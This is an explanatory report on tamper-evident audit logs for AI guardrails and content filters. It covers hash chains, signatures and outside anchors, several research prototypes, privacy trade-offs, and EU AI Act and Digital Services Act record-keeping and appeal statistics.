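The bank's filter masks at scores of 50 or higher, so it let through the second message, which scored 47 and contained a real account number. Suppose an employee later changes that score from 47 to 17 so that the miss no longer looks close to the threshold. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 7 × 62 + 17 = 451, or 51, which doesn't match the stored 81. If the employee also replaces the 81 with 51, the third hash should be 15, but the log contains 25. The edit stays detectable until the employee recalculates every later hash.

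Cutting off the end of the log is much easier. If the employee deletes records 2 and 3, only record 1 remains, and its hash of 62 is still correct. The shorter chain passes every check because nothing in it shows that more records once followed.

A digital signature on each record helps against recalculation, since the employee can't sign the altered records without the secret key. But signatures don't reveal when records have been deleted from the end of the log, because the remaining records are still validly signed. To expose such deletions, the bank needs an outside anchor, which means regularly sending the latest hash and the number of records to someone it doesn't control. If an auditor has been sent "three records, hash 25", the bank can't present a log with one record as complete.

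| Change to the log | Chain alone reveals it | Signatures reveal it | Outside anchor reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing one record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing one record and recalculating the rest | No | Yes, unless the editor has the key | Yes |
| Cutting off the end | No | No | Yes |
| Never writing a record | No | No | No |

The last column applies only to records that existed when the bank last sent a hash. If the bank sends one every hour, an employee can still remove records added since the last hash unnoticed.

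*PerceptFence*, a filter for assistants that watch a user's screen, does not detect when entries are deleted from the end of its log, as its designers acknowledge. Its check accepts even an empty log. The software also keeps the log in memory, so a crash would erase it.

### Writing the record before giving the verdict

A log can be missing records even if no one has tampered with it. If a guardrail returns its verdict before storing the record, a crash in between leaves an action with no record. The opposite happened in Shaw's tests, described earlier, where the service recorded decisions that never reached the client.

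Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, presents a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2 that can wait until a record is stored before it returns the verdict. The client gets a signed receipt with the verdict, and one field shows whether the software waited. Beshane measured how waiting affected performance on one computer, using a simple text-pattern policy.

| What the software does before answering | Median delay | Requests per second |
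|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and keeps no record | 0.001 ms | 1,700,000 |
| Signs a record but doesn't wait for storage | 0.14 ms | 27,000 |
| Waits until the record is in storage | 16 ms | 240 |

A customer wouldn't notice a 16-millisecond delay in a conversation with a language model. The limit of 240 requests a second could matter more. A service with a million requests a day averages only about 12 a second, but a large provider would need many separate logs. Adding parallel workers didn't raise the limit, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. With eight workers, the delay rose to about 32 milliseconds.

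When storage fails, the prototype stops issuing verdicts instead of continuing with a gap in the log. An operator with customers waiting may be tempted to switch to the faster mode, and the receipts would then show that the records weren't yet safe. If a client loses its connection before the verdict arrives, it can resend the request and get the original decision without creating a second record. This would fix part of the mismatch Shaw found.

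A customer who keeps the receipt can demand the matching record, so the operator can't delete it unnoticed. But an operator who holds the signing key could still show different histories to different customers, who would find out only by comparing what they were shown or using an outside witness. Beshane also points out that a signature doesn't prove that the software applied the policy.

### Tracing a verdict back to its data

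An intact log may still leave out where the evidence came from. Suppose the bank's filter blocks a payment because the recipient is on a fraud list that a nightly job built by merging two tables. The filter's log will contain only the name of the list, even if the job matched the wrong customers.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that records data processing and AI decisions in one hash chain. Each entry is one of six types: a source, a retrieval, a transformation, a model's output, a decision or a person's sign-off. Each entry also links to the entries it depends on. In Nakrani's example, the conclusion that third-quarter revenue was $4.2 million links to a step that summed figures by quarter, which links to a file called ledger.csv. A reviewer can start from the conclusion and get every earlier step in order.

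The links show only what the programmer chose to record, and they don't show whether the evidence was any good. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the records that AI agents leave, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. A reviewer who sees that the fraud list led to the block would still have to check whether the recipient belongs on it.

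Nakrani tested the chain by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change. This confirms that the code works as designed, but the paper doesn't discuss removing entries from the end of the chain, which the check it describes couldn't detect. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the file could recalculate the whole chain, and leaves anchoring the chain outside the file for future work.

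The library is fast enough for most uses. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

### Recording the options that were rejected

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a fuller record for systems that choose among several ways to reach a goal. Suppose a compliance officer asks for a report on a European dataset. The system might reject a service hosted in the United States because a rule restricts where the data may go, then choose among the remaining services. Its record lists the options, why the system rejected some of them and why it made its final choice.

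Chernov compared this record with an ordinary admission log, which comes from a checker that accepts or rejects a single proposed action. The table shows which questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

| Auditor's question | Brain API's record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
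| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a permitted alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone re-derive the decision from the record? | Yes | No |

For most guardrails, the difference would be smaller than the score of six to two suggests. Chernov chose the questions, and three of the four that the admission log failed are about choosing among options, which an admission checker never does. The bank's filter resembles the checker because it judges one message at a time. Brain API's record also got full marks even though the prototype saved nothing about the decision's context and mentioned the policy version only in an error message.

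The last question is the most relevant to guardrails. Chernov re-derived all ten decisions by taking the highest-ranked option that the record marked as permitted. But the test would also have succeeded if the system had wrongly marked a forbidden option as permitted.

A separate test was better at finding mistakes because someone other than Chernov had supplied the expected verdicts. Chernov compared the prototype's verdicts with those published in a library of policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. In the first run, the two agreed in 37 of 42 cases. All five disagreements involved exemptions that the prototype couldn't express, and all 42 verdicts matched after Chernov added them. The prototype could still express only 28 of the library's 49 policies.

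Chernov then tried example policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, and found a more serious error. The prototype allowed any request that no rule forbade, while Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it.

### Tests without reviewers

All four prototypes were tested by their own designers, and none of the tests measured whether a record helps a person make a better decision. Nakrani measured speed and detected changes, and Beshane measured speed and recovery after restarts. *PerceptFence*'s main tests concern how well it hides sensitive text. Chernov counted the questions that could be answered from a record but left testing whether practitioners can use it for later.

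Designers' own test results can also be wrong. Beshane reports rebuilding RuntimeGuard-AI because its released software didn't reproduce the performance claimed in the first paper about it.

A reviewer may miss an answer even when the record contains it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the complete log contained the evidence against each unsafe request, but people who saw it still approved about a third of those requests. Chernov's comparison would have given that log full credit for every question it could answer.

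The gap extends beyond these four systems. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. No benchmark they catalogued tested the whole chain from evidence to outcome. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

### Complete logs and private data

The most useful audit records for reviewers often pose the greatest risk to customers. A reviewer deciding whether ten digits are an account number needs to see the digits and the surrounding message, but a log that keeps both for every customer is an attractive target for thieves.

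One remedy is to store only a hash of the text. AuditWeave can do this for source documents, so an organisation can later prove which version of a file informed a decision without copying the file into the log. Someone still has to keep the original elsewhere, because a reviewer can't judge a message from its hash. Beshane also warns that hashes don't hide values that are easy to guess. The bank used a keyed hash for this reason.

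Hash chains also create a problem when a customer asks the bank to delete personal data. If the chained record contains the message, deleting it breaks the chain, and an auditor can't distinguish this lawful deletion from a cover-up. If the bank instead stores the message separately and puts only a keyed hash of it in the chain, it can delete the message and leave the chain intact. But nobody can review the guardrail's verdict on a deleted message, so the bank would need to settle any dispute about the verdict before deleting the message.

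Redaction keeps part of the text readable, but it misses some secrets and removes some useful words. *PerceptFence* tested its redaction software on 480 artificial technical support screens, which a computer rendered, blurred and read back as text. The software removed 889 of 968 secrets and personal details, or 92%, compared with 58% for Microsoft's Presidio. On types of screen held back for testing, it removed 97% of the secrets and personal details but kept only 76% of the words needed for the task. A log redacted this way would still contain some secrets, and a reviewer would sometimes lack the words that explain a verdict.

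Redacting the log is especially unhelpful when the dispute is about whether the filter was right to redact something. If the log replaces the customer's digits with "bank account number", it keeps the filter's label but removes the digits a reviewer would need to check it.

Limiting access avoids this loss, because the bank can keep the full message and show it only to reviewers on the case. Access limits don't protect against a dishonest reviewer or a stolen login, though a separate log of who opened each message would make misuse easier to trace. The bank could also keep the full text for a few weeks and a reduced record for longer. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem.

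### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require records and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as scoring loan applications, and AI in some regulated products. The bank's support filter would probably fall outside these rules.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
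| 14 | Providers | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Organisations that use the system | Assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |

The required log could contain little detail. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 12* requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. Those systems must log the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention the rule applied, the reason for a decision or protection against tampering.

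*Article 14* deals more directly with reviewers who trust a filter too much. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to interpret its output, to disregard or reverse it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Bono's analysts knew how often the agent's labels were wrong and still missed 46% of the planted threats. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

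The organisation that uses the system controls much of that context, including how long the queue is and how much time reviewers have for each case. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court or regulator could read "support" to include enough time, but the article doesn't limit a reviewer's workload.

None of these four duties applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to these dates, partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so companies still lack an official standard for what a sufficient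 log contains.

Since 2 December 2026, another part of the same amendment has prohibited providers from offering AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, which should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such output. A log of blocked requests couldn't demonstrate this by itself, because it doesn't show how many harmful requests got through. A provider would also need to test the system with known harmful requests.

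### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act already applies to online services that host users' content. It covers a platform's decision to remove a post, but wasn't written for a guardrail that blocks a private request to a chatbot. Still, platforms use automated filters on a huge scale, so the Act provides the largest real-world test of mandatory record-keeping.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the content broke, and how to appeal. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether the service used automation to find the content or decide what to do with it.

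Under Article 20, users of all but the smallest platforms can complain for free for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to decide complaints. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so the process can reveal misses as well as false blocks.

If a platform deletes its detailed logs after exactly six months and a user complains on the last permitted day, the evidence may be gone before staff review the complaint. To avoid this, a platform would need to keep records somewhat longer than the complaint period and suspend deletion while a case is open.

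Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Platforms must remove personal data first, and the database doesn't contain the posts themselves. Outsiders can therefore count decisions and compare the stated reasons, but they can't check whether a decision was right.

### Hundreds of millions of entries

The Commission opened the database in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They also compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies.

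Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million entries from two months of the same period. According to the platforms, automated systems detected and decided most of the cases, but X reported only manual decisions. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences in content and policy may explain some of that gap, but so may differences in what each company counts as a decision, and the entries don't show how much each contributes.

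Many entries also give little information about the reason. One of the most common categories was "scope of platform service", which means roughly that the content didn't belong on the platform. A user can't tell from this what to change, and an auditor can't use it to compare two platforms' rules. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion in what they disclosed.

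These studies cover the database's first months, and the Commission has since changed its reporting categories, so newer entries may be more consistent. Even with better categories, the database would still lack the posts themselves, and a platform could file complete and consistent entries even if it had wrongly removed a large number of harmless posts.

The volume of decisions may encourage platforms to give generic reasons. At 3.5 million decisions a day, nobody can write each statement by hand, so platforms have to generate them from templates. A templated statement can be accurate if the filter records which rule it applied and which part of the post triggered it. If the filter produces only a score, the statement can't include anything more specific.

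### What reversed decisions reveal

Unlike the database, an appeal involves someone looking at the disputed content again. The European Commission has reported that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years of the Act, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, though its decisions don't bind the platform. The Commission reported that these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

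Neither figure is the error rate of moderation, because people who believe a decision was wrong are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them wrongly, and users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |

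If staff decide every appeal correctly, they will reverse 5,000 of 14,500 decisions, or 34%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. They will also leave 45,000 wrong removals in place because nobody appealed them. If a platform made appeals harder, only its most determined users might appeal, and its reversal rate could rise or fall without any change in the filter.

The cases that reach independent bodies are even less typical, since only some users persist that far. Some reversals also happen for procedural reasons. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, may decide for the user by default when the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. Such a decision doesn't establish whether the platform's verdict was wrong.

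Reversals are still useful for finding particular faults. If users win most appeals against one rule and few against another, the platform has a good reason to examine the first rule, provided its log names the rule behind each removal. To estimate how often the filter is wrong overall, the platform would also need to review a random sample of decisions, including posts that the filter left up and nobody reported. Article 15 of the Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but those figures are comparable only if the platforms drew their samples and judged mistakes in similar ways.
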